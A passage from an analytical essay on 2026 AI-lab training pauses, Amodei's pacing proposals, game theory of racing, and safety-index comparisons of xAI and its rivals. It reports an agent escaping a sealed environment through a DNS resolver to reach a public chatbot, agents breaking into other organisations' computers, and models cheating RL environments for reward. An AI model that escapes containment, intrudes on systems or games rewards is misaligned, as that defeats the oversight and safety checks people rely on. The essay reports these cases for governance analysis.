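Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter far too mild. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Many of the senior signatories who made the letter newsworthy would probably not have signed one with his wording.

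### Amodei's first essay and the endorsements

By September the requests had begun to reach the companies themselves. On September 4 the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter calling on all frontier developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate together and outsiders would verify. Its writers still wanted laws, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

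Altman was also considering a voluntary safety pause, coordinated with rival developers, and discussed it at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training could have freed some computing power for customers, so safety may not have been the only reason to consider it.

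Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, each addressed to different people:

1. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices and training. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
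2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support. One obstacle is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

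Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately. It does not slow AI development by itself, but it lets outsiders check whether a company that promises to slow down has done so. Such checks were the second of Anthropic's conditions in June.

Amodei also explained why he now supported a slowdown. In 2023, he had seen little sense in one because he questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so he wrote that studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

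Altman and Musk both endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. A caption in The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) says both men backed Amodei's call for companies to slow down. This slightly overstates Musk's support, since he did not accept the whole plan.

Altman announced that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it would be an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said the company had to work out what safety and alignment would require, and how the industry and governments could cooperate. Postponing a share offering does not slow AI development, but it spares OpenAI, for a while, from public shareholders who might object to an expensive pause. Anthropic did go public in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay.

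### OpenAI's pauses

Before Altman endorsed the essay, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, following the Hugging Face attack. It gave the details on 18 August, after the pause had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At that point, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI also now uses computing power for new monitoring, about a fifth as much as it takes to run the models being monitored.

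Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means companies give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. Meeting a safety standard is a better test than the length of a pause, but it depends on how well the company judges when it is ready.

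OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after announcing the pause. On 20 September, an agent doing an information-search task in a supposedly sealed environment reached a public chatbot after finding that it could send messages through a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The agent did not attack anyone, but the August improvements were supposed to prevent such an escape. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded that those improvements were insufficient.

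In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It said it would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for others. OpenAI says it resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. A stated condition for restarting makes a pause more credible, but OpenAI both set the condition and decided when it had met it.

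During that pause OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers want, but OpenAI needed to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The same persistence had driven the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing suited OpenAI, but its stated reason is consistent with how its models had behaved all summer.

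### Anthropic's pauses, and the two companies that did not announce one

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it too had paused some training over the summer. For several weeks it had stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models while it built software to catch attempts to escape. Most of the training had since resumed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought the two companies now seemed to be competing to appear more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left.

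Anthropic had also slowed parts of its work before any of the incidents became public. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as letting a model earn rewards by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

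Anthropic calls this pacing within a company and distinguishes it from pacing across the whole field, which it says needs governments and industry to act together. A company can stop to repair faulty training tasks on its own and gets a better model by doing so, whereas a slowdown across the field mostly benefits everyone else.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls. Gizmodo argued that the companies could look like champions of safety without taking much initiative.

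| Company | Step | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release, summer 2026 | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Smaller training runs |
| OpenAI | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, 20 September | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic | Paused riskier reinforcement learning, August | Several weeks | Other training |
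| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model, November | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |
| Google DeepMind | No pause announced by 2 September | | |
| xAI | No pause announced by 2 September | | |

The last two rows are based on a 2 September report by Nolan, who counted Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal a pause. Google said Gemini had behaved acceptably in its three break-ins, and if Google believed this, it had less reason to pause. In July, Hassabis had proposed that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown, in which case Google would not decide the timing.

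xAI released Grok 4.7, which is larger than its predecessor, on 21 September, the day after OpenAI's second pause began. Musk could say that he had never accepted Amodei's whole plan, or that xAI cannot set the pace of the industry if others are ahead of it. But a company that trains larger models while a rival has stopped is giving that rival a reason to restart.

### The second essay and the six-week delay

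On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would be built on five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing of the most capable models. Under the law, the government could block a model's public release or its use inside a company if the danger was unacceptable. States could go further in most areas, a clear change from the draft bill Anthropic had been showing lawmakers.

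The speed limit addresses full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make later models more capable. The wait would give people time to study the new model, and staff could continue their research with older models in the meantime.

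Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This commitment is broader than anything in the company's current safety framework, but it applies only if Anthropic changes its mind.

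Amodei also announced steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait he wants the law to impose.

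Commenters on a LessWrong post that quoted the announcement disagreed about how significant the pause was (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out from the essay. A third commenter thought an employee would probably expose a false claim this public.

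### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reached a very different figure using their computer model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days across simulated outcomes. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

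A six-week delay can set Anthropic back by only a few days because its research continues. Its staff keep improving their methods with existing models, and they can use what they learn when pretraining begins in January. They lose the extra help that the new model would have given them during those weeks. If that help would have made their research 6% faster, to take an illustrative figure, they would lose about two and a half days of progress over the 42 days.

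Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait for the same reason. The delay happens once, whereas the wait would apply to every new frontier model, including later ones that could speed up research far more. He estimates that if Anthropic's wait stayed in force the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That assumes, generously, that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. All these figures are very uncertain.

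Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, while Lifland is describing how much time it gives the world. A company can give up much of its lead and hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system. Lifland's figure also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If better security stops a thief from copying the next model, the delay will have been worth much more than three days.

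Amodei and Lifland's larger disagreement is over how much time safety needs. Amodei hopes a year or two of extra work would greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume research only if China refused and was determined to race, and even then slowly.

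### Why each company waits for the others

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that he signed the July letter because nobody was willing to stop alone, so everyone had to coordinate. A simple game shows how two imaginary companies, Arbor and Quill, can both want a slowdown without either starting one. Each can slow down or race, and the numbers measure how good each result is for each company, counting profit, influence and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

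| | Quill slows | Quill races |
|---|---|---|
| Arbor slows | Arbor 3, Quill 3 | Arbor 0, Quill 4 |
| Arbor races | Arbor 4, Quill 0 | Arbor 1, Quill 1 |

If Quill slows, Arbor gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Quill races, Arbor gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Arbor therefore does better by racing whatever Quill does. The same is true of Quill, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

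In this game, Arbor's chief executive can sincerely call for a slowdown and approve a larger training run the next morning. An agreement binding both companies would raise Arbor's result from 1 to 3, while slowing alone would lower it from 1 to 0. Calling for a slowdown has almost no downside for Arbor and might bring about such an agreement.

A government could make slowing the better choice by fining any company that races. With a penalty of 2, a company that races gets 2 instead of 4 if its rival slows, and −1 instead of 1 if its rival also races. Slowing is then better in both cases. This works only if someone can detect cheating and someone can punish it. Amodei's embedded evaluators could detect it, but only a government can punish it, which is one good reason for companies to take their requests to Washington.

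But the first table gives the highest score to a company that races alone, which is hard to reconcile with the four leaders' warnings. An AI that escaped control and killed everyone would also kill whoever built it. Suppose racing alone is therefore worth 2 instead of 4, and the other scores stay the same. Arbor now prefers to slow if Quill slows, since that scores 3 instead of 2, and prefers to race only if Quill races. If Arbor thinks Quill will slow with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half.

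In this second game, neither company needs the threat of a fine to slow down, only good evidence that the other will probably slow too. Leaders who believe their own warnings should be closer to the second game than the first, so one would expect them to work hard to prove their restraint to rivals. Anthropic's offer to be the first to admit evaluators fits that expectation. The summer pauses fit it poorly, because rivals cannot respond to a pause they don't know about. OpenAI gave the details of its two-week pause only after it had ended, and Anthropic gave its details only after most of its training had resumed.

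Another reason to race, even for leaders who strongly fear catastrophe, is the belief that their own company would develop AI more safely than its rivals. RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic by arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast and only 60% when somebody else does. The reasoning is valid if those numbers are right. But OpenAI's leaders could believe the same about their own company. Both companies would then race for the sake of safety, though at most one could be right about which was safer.

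### The companies that slowed anyway

The first game predicts that no company slows down alone, yet OpenAI did so twice, and Anthropic did so in August and November. OpenAI's pauses are easier to explain because its agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and another attack could have brought lawsuits, angry governments and lost customers. For a few weeks, racing was worse for OpenAI than pausing, whatever its competitors did. A company would not have this incentive to pause if a danger gave no visible warning.

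Anthropic's November delay is harder to fit into the game, because no incident prompted it. The delay may have set the company back less than Amodei implied. OpenAI had lost about three and a half weeks to its own two pauses, though at a different stage of training, so Anthropic did not lose a full six weeks to its rival. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not think the delay had badly damaged the company's position.

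Amodei's own explanation, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is that a company with responsible practices attracts better staff and customers, and rivals then copy it. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become much more interested in it. If this is true, slowing down brings a reward that the table leaves out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence in order to lead by example, which pushes its rivals to build faster as well as more carefully. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

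The game also oversimplifies the decision by treating it as a single choice between two options. Companies choose again every month and can see some of what their rivals did the month before. They can pause briefly, watch whether others follow, and resume if nobody does. Some people in the industry credited the July letter with the summer pauses, and cooperation may grow this way without a law. Cooperation becomes harder with each additional company, since any one of them can race while the others wait.

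Companies could reduce the guesswork by agreeing in advance on what would make them stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the research group GovAI, proposes that developers pause together when tests find that a model has dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if a model proved sufficiently dangerous. Neither the July letter nor the three steps in Amodei's September essay specified a test result that would require anyone to stop.

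So far OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a company will accept a delay of some weeks, particularly after a frightening incident. Neither has delayed long enough to lose its place among the leaders, and in the game, no company makes that sacrifice alone. A binding agreement between American companies could make the sacrifice unnecessary, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over them at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If Lifland is right that safety work needs many years, the American companies would use up that lead long before they finished it.

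## Whether xAI is an outlier or an extreme case

By early September 2026, neither xAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a pause in training. Most of xAI's failings also appear at one or more of the other companies, usually in a milder form, so xAI is mainly an extreme case of a general pattern. It is an outlier in two respects. Outsiders can find almost no work there on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and nobody inside the company can overrule Musk.

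### How to tell the two apart

xAI is an extreme case if it has the same failings as the other three companies, from the same causes, but to a greater degree. It is an outlier if it has failings that the others lack, or has the same failings for reasons that don't apply to them. Suppose four drivers share a road with a limit of 60 miles an hour. If three drive at 75 and the fourth at 110, the fourth is an extreme case, and all four are probably speeding for the same reason. If the fourth also drives at 75 but has no brakes, that driver is an outlier because the other cars don't have that fault.

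If xAI is an extreme case, the other three companies should also fall well short of good practice, share most of its failings, and behave more like it as pressure on them grows. If it is an outlier, they should be close to good practice, and xAI should be far below them for reasons specific to it. The answer affects what would help, because if the failings have a shared cause, fixing xAI alone would leave that cause in place.

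### How the Institute grades the companies

The AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of the four companies on the same questions. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators at nine companies. The indicators include whether a company runs human uplift trials and whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. The Institute also sent each company a 35-question survey.

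Seven outside researchers and governance specialists then graded each company in six domains, though not every reviewer graded every domain. They used fixed standards, not a curve, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six results. An A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
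|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 |

Some letter grades differ between the Institute's text and its scorecard. OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in the text and a C in the scorecard. The C fits its score better, since a C+ starts at 2.3. The text also says no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, but the best grade in the scorecard is a D+. The numerical scores are the same throughout, so they are more reliable.

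Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, an average of 2.32. That average is 1.68 points below an A, and xAI is another 1.67 points below that. On average, then, the other three companies fall short of an A by about half as much as xAI does.

The same numbers partly support calling xAI an outlier. The top three companies are within 0.65 points of one another, and xAI is 1.36 points below the lowest of them. In the full Index, however, Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) fall between Google DeepMind and xAI, while DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) are below xAI. xAI looks isolated mainly because this four-company comparison leaves out the companies it most resembles.

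xAI is not equally far behind in every domain. If an F counts as zero, it trails the average of the other three by about 1.2 points on existential safety and 1.3 on safety frameworks, but by about 2.2 on both current harms and governance. It comes closest to its rivals on the problem that none of them has solved and on what they write in their policies. It is furthest behind on the harm its products have done and on whether anyone can hold it to account.

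### How far to trust the grades

The panel is not neutral about extreme risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against such risk, and that reviewers such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger share its concerns. Krueger initiated the 2023 extinction statement, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence.

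None of this explains xAI's position. None of the four leaders signed the call for a ban, so that indicator can't account for differences between their companies. Leaving out the existential safety domain would not change the companies' order and would slightly widen the gap between xAI and the others.

Missing information is a more serious problem. The Institute relies mainly on what companies publish and has to assume that their official reports are true. xAI did not return the survey, so it lost the chance to describe unpublished work. Returning the survey is also one of the indicators. But even if xAI's answers had raised its grade by a full letter in every domain, it would have scored 1.65, well below Google DeepMind's 2.01.

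xAI has also fallen quickly. In December 2025 it came fourth of eight companies, at the head of a group that Fortune (2025) listed with grades of D or D-. By July it was seventh of nine. Part of the fall may come from a change in what the Institute measured, because the new edition added an indicator for serious incidents and another for military work. The incidents indicator arrived just after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

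The evidence stops too early to include OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins that Anthropic and Google later disclosed, or the summer's pauses. It also misses xAI's June framework and fuller model cards. A new edition could therefore narrow the gap by lowering the other companies' ratings and raising xAI's. At the start of December, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition.

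### A rating of the policies alone

The nonprofit SaferAI has compared the companies' safety frameworks without considering their conduct. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%.

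On paper, then, xAI is closer to Google DeepMind than Google DeepMind is to OpenAI. xAI tied with Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 21% for analysing risks, and beat Google DeepMind by 16% to 12% on governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. It trails Google DeepMind overall only because it scored 5% on the measures a company promises to take against the dangers it finds, compared with 27% for Google DeepMind, 38% for OpenAI and 41% for Anthropic. Without that dimension, xAI would have finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind but still well behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored 49% and 35% on governance.

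Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best practice of any rival on every criterion would score 54%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 29%, which is 25 points lower, while xAI is 38 points lower. The other three companies' average shortfall is therefore about two-thirds of xAI's, compared with half in the Index. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that xAI resembles its rivals more in its policies than in its conduct.

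The study also has limits. It takes each policy at face value, so a company with a good written policy will score well even if it behaves badly. It scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pause pledge. It is also not wholly independent of the Index, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators for the Index's safety frameworks domain, although the Institute's reviewers did their own grading.

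### Companies whose leaders do not warn

Poor safety practice doesn't always mean a wide gap between a leader's warnings and a company's conduct, since a company is unlikely to do much to prevent a catastrophe its leader doesn't believe in. The French developer Mistral scored 0.33 in the Index, about half of xAI's score. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and the pursuit of AGI a "pseudo-religious endeavor". He thinks the biggest danger in the near future is AI's influence on how people think and vote.

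Mistral's gap is therefore small, despite its low grade. It has still broken a promise, since it signed the Seoul commitments and has not published a safety framework. The company told Axios that the Index penalises open models like its own, which let customers add the controls they need and let outsiders inspect the system. It also objected to a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. People can reject both arguments without accusing Mensch of hypocrisy.

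xAI is not the only company with a worried leader and an F for existential safety. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, which goes further than anything the four leaders signed that year. Yet Z.ai has no published safety framework and also got an F. One reviewer described its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity". Z.ai could reply that Chinese developers answer to binding rules, so they have less need for voluntary policies.

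Anthropic's case shows that a high grade does not guarantee a narrow gap either. The Institute named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as companies whose "reassuring public messaging" departs from their commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. "Reassuring" fits poorly with Musk's statement in court that AI could kill everyone, but xAI's conduct does depart from his public message. The Institute left Anthropic off that list but found elsewhere that Amodei's warnings had sharpened while the company's commitments had weakened. Anthropic's gap had therefore widened, even though its practice was still the best of the four.

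### Competition and SpaceX's rental income

If the same causes affect all four companies, an explanation that fits the other three should fit xAI at least as well. The most common explanation is competition. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Fortune that without regulation, the race between companies overrides their safety precautions. If he is right, we would expect companies to weaken their promises as the race tightens, and those that are behind to take the fewest precautions.

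Anthropic and OpenAI have included provisions about rivals' conduct in their frameworks. The three companies at the top of the Index also build the most capable models. Competition explains why leaders ask for rules that would bind every company, as the game between two imaginary companies showed.

Competition does not explain why companies neglect safety measures that would hardly slow them down. Stelling and colleagues found the greatest room for improvement in governance, where a company that copied its rivals' best practices would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Naming the person who can halt a release takes little time and no computing power. A company in a hurry might still avoid it, because that person might halt a release. But companies in the same race have scored from 2.66 down to 0.65, so something else must account for the differences.

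Competition also explains xAI's conduct less well than it used to. In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic a supercomputer. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) described it as the world's biggest. Musk now wrote that nobody at Anthropic had "set off my evil detector", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, commented that a company trying to stay at the frontier doesn't give up computing capacity. He thought the deal made Grok less likely to remain a frontier model.

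Under the original terms, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a commentary by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), cites a larger figure from Anthropic's prospectus from October, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. According to the prospectus, neither side can give notice before January 2027.

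Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue almost tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, overtaking revenue from Starlink, its satellite internet business. At the original rate, Anthropic's rent for three months would be $3.75 billion, about half of that AI revenue.

Musk therefore profits when a rival expands, whether or not Grok catches up. A long slowdown across the industry would reduce demand for his computers, which gives him a commercial reason to dislike one, separate from any fear of losing the race. Analysts told Roytburg that the lease had more to do with SpaceX's upcoming share offering than with Anthropic.

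A more generous interpretation is that Musk thinks Anthropic is a careful developer, so renting it computers that Grok could have used may make the world safer. Anthropic can also argue that the deal improves safety, because xAI can't train on the computers Anthropic rents. But Anthropic is also paying at least $15 billion a year to SpaceX, which owns xAI, the company with the worst safety grades of the four, and SpaceX can spend that money on Grok.

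### The careful builder and Musk's case for xAI

Many people at these companies believe that a careful developer does more good at the frontier than by staying out. If so, its presence should raise the standard. A crude check is to see how the four companies' average Index score of 1.90 changes when each company is left out. It falls to 1.65 without Anthropic, 1.77 without OpenAI and 1.86 without Google DeepMind, but rises to 2.32 without xAI. By this measure, the first three can claim to raise the standard, Google DeepMind only just, while xAI lowers it. The check treats the companies as equally important and ignores how much each one speeds up the others, an effect that could cancel out even Anthropic's contribution.

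Being better than one's rivals is also a low bar. Russell wants developers to prove they can keep the chance of losing control below one in a hundred million a year, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. In Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, he says they admit to one in ten, one in five or even one in three. A one in ten chance spread over ten years is roughly 1% a year, a million times his limit, and the difference between a C+ and an F is unlikely to close much of that gap.

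The belief explains much of Anthropic's conduct, including its offer to admit embedded evaluators before anyone else. It does less to explain why Anthropic circulated a federal bill in 2026 with weaker limits than Amodei had called for, since a company that builds AI to raise standards has little reason to propose lower ones.

Musk made his own version of the argument when he introduced xAI in July 2023. He said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he wanted to build it well and give the world an alternative to OpenAI and Google. His plan was to make an AI that was as curious and truthful as possible. He argued that such a system would want to understand the universe, and that it would protect humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without.

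The plan rightly addresses what an AI would want, which matters a great deal if nobody can control it. But an AI could find people interesting without caring about them. A biologist who finds mice fascinating may keep them in cages, and a curious AI could satisfy its curiosity with a few thousand people. The argument also depends on curiosity surviving training, when a company rewards its models for many other things, such as finishing a customer's work.

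xAI has followed the plan only in part. Its choice of an honesty test as the criterion for loss of control makes more sense in the light of Musk's theory. But the company later dropped that criterion, and Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions was a strange one for a system whose purpose is to find the truth. By August 2026 Musk's argument had become simpler: AI was going to escape human control anyway, so his company had to build it first.

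### Warnings that sell products or burden rivals

Sceptics think the warnings are a commercial tool. Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, and Mensch believes some large companies exaggerate existential risk to get rules that would shut out smaller competitors. If they are right, warnings should intensify before product launches and share offerings, and stop when they start to cost money.

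Anthropic's timing fits some of this. It called its Mythos model dangerous when introducing it, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing about two months before the company went public. The other leaders' timing fits less well. Musk warned about AI in 2014 and Altman in 2015, years before either had a chatbot to sell. Altman became more reassuring in 2025, when OpenAI had far more to sell than in 2023.

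Warning that a product is dangerous may convince customers that it is powerful, but it may also lead a government to take it off the market. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, within days of its release. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's next model later faced similar restrictions.

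Burdening rivals is the easier motive to check, because the text of laws is public. The state laws that Anthropic supported exempt small developers from most duties, which a rule meant to crush start-ups would not do. xAI has asked for no such rules since it was founded, though Musk personally supported SB 1047. His warnings do sometimes help him against a particular competitor, as when he told jurors in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI could kill everyone.

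People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Mistral gives away models that strict rules on release could make illegal, so Mensch's scepticism is as convenient for him as Amodei's alarm may be for Amodei. A commercial motive doesn't show that either man is insincere, because people often sincerely believe what benefits them.

### Leaders who do not steer their companies

A leader's warnings may be sincere even if the leader lacks the power to act on them. If that were the main cause of the gap between warnings and conduct, the gap should be widest at the companies whose leaders have the least power. This explains Google well, because Hassabis does not control lobbying or product releases. The Institute's reviewers contrasted his public messages with the company, which they found "largely uncooperative on policy".

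A leader's lack of power can't explain xAI's conduct. Musk has more power over his company than the other leaders have over theirs, yet xAI has the lowest score. Anthropic has the highest, and its chief executive answers to a board that outsiders can come to control. Four companies are too few to prove that powerful leaders make companies less safe, but these results do show that leaders' lack of power is not the whole problem.

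A related possibility that fits xAI better is that Musk doesn't express his views through his company. Reviewers found xAI silent on most policy questions apart from his own support for SB 1047, and noted a gap between his statements and the company's. He runs several businesses and posts to a vast audience every day, and few of his posts become policies that xAI's engineers have to follow. This doesn't excuse the gap, because Musk could turn his warnings into company rules by writing a memo, whereas Hassabis would need Google's consent.

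OpenAI falls somewhere in between. Its executives act on their own behalf as well as the company's, so Brockman could finance opponents of strict state laws while OpenAI welcomed one of those laws. Outsiders can't easily tell which position represents the company. Altman has enough control over OpenAI to have paused its training twice, so he can't blame a lack of power for the rest of the gap between his warnings and the company's conduct.

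### Policies kept apart from daily work

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described another way an organisation's conduct can differ from its words. They argued that organisations adopt formal rules partly because governments, customers and peers expect them to. Following those rules strictly would often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the rules to look respectable but work as before, without close inspection.

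One would then expect AI companies to adopt safety frameworks when outsiders demand them, the frameworks to resemble one another more than the companies' conduct does, and test results to have only a weak influence on decisions. xAI matches this description closely. It finished its framework after the Seoul deadline, and about a week later it released a model that failed one of the framework's criteria. Its scores are also closer to its rivals' in SaferAI's rating of documents than in the Index, which also covers conduct.

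The other companies show milder signs of the same problem. Google DeepMind does not name a decision-maker in its framework. Reviewers found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's whistleblowing policies were better than their treatment of staff. The Institute also found that several companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, often without adding numerical thresholds or independent audits.

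But Meyer and Rowan's theory doesn't easily explain why Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge. A company that never intends to follow a rule loses nothing by leaving it in place. Anthropic accepted heavy criticism to remove its pledge, which suggests that it expected the pledge to constrain it. OpenAI likewise began revising its framework when a model was about to reach the Critical threshold, so it too seems to have taken its rules seriously.

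California's SB 53 gives companies a different reason to rewrite their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer can now be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Even a promise a company never meant to keep now carries a small legal risk. That could help explain why xAI deleted its numerical limits in June, after publicly missing one of them. But $1 million is very little to SpaceX, and xAI may have deleted the honesty limit for the better reason that it was a poor limit.

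### What is peculiar to xAI

Competition and the gap between written policy and actual work account for most of what xAI has in common with the other three companies. Both affect all four, but they affect xAI more strongly because it started later and has faced less outside pressure to put its policies into practice. The companies have also become more alike, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened their promises to stop while xAI added safety tests and began giving outside evaluators unrestricted models. We would expect this convergence from companies under similar pressures, and it is hard to explain if xAI is a special case in every respect.

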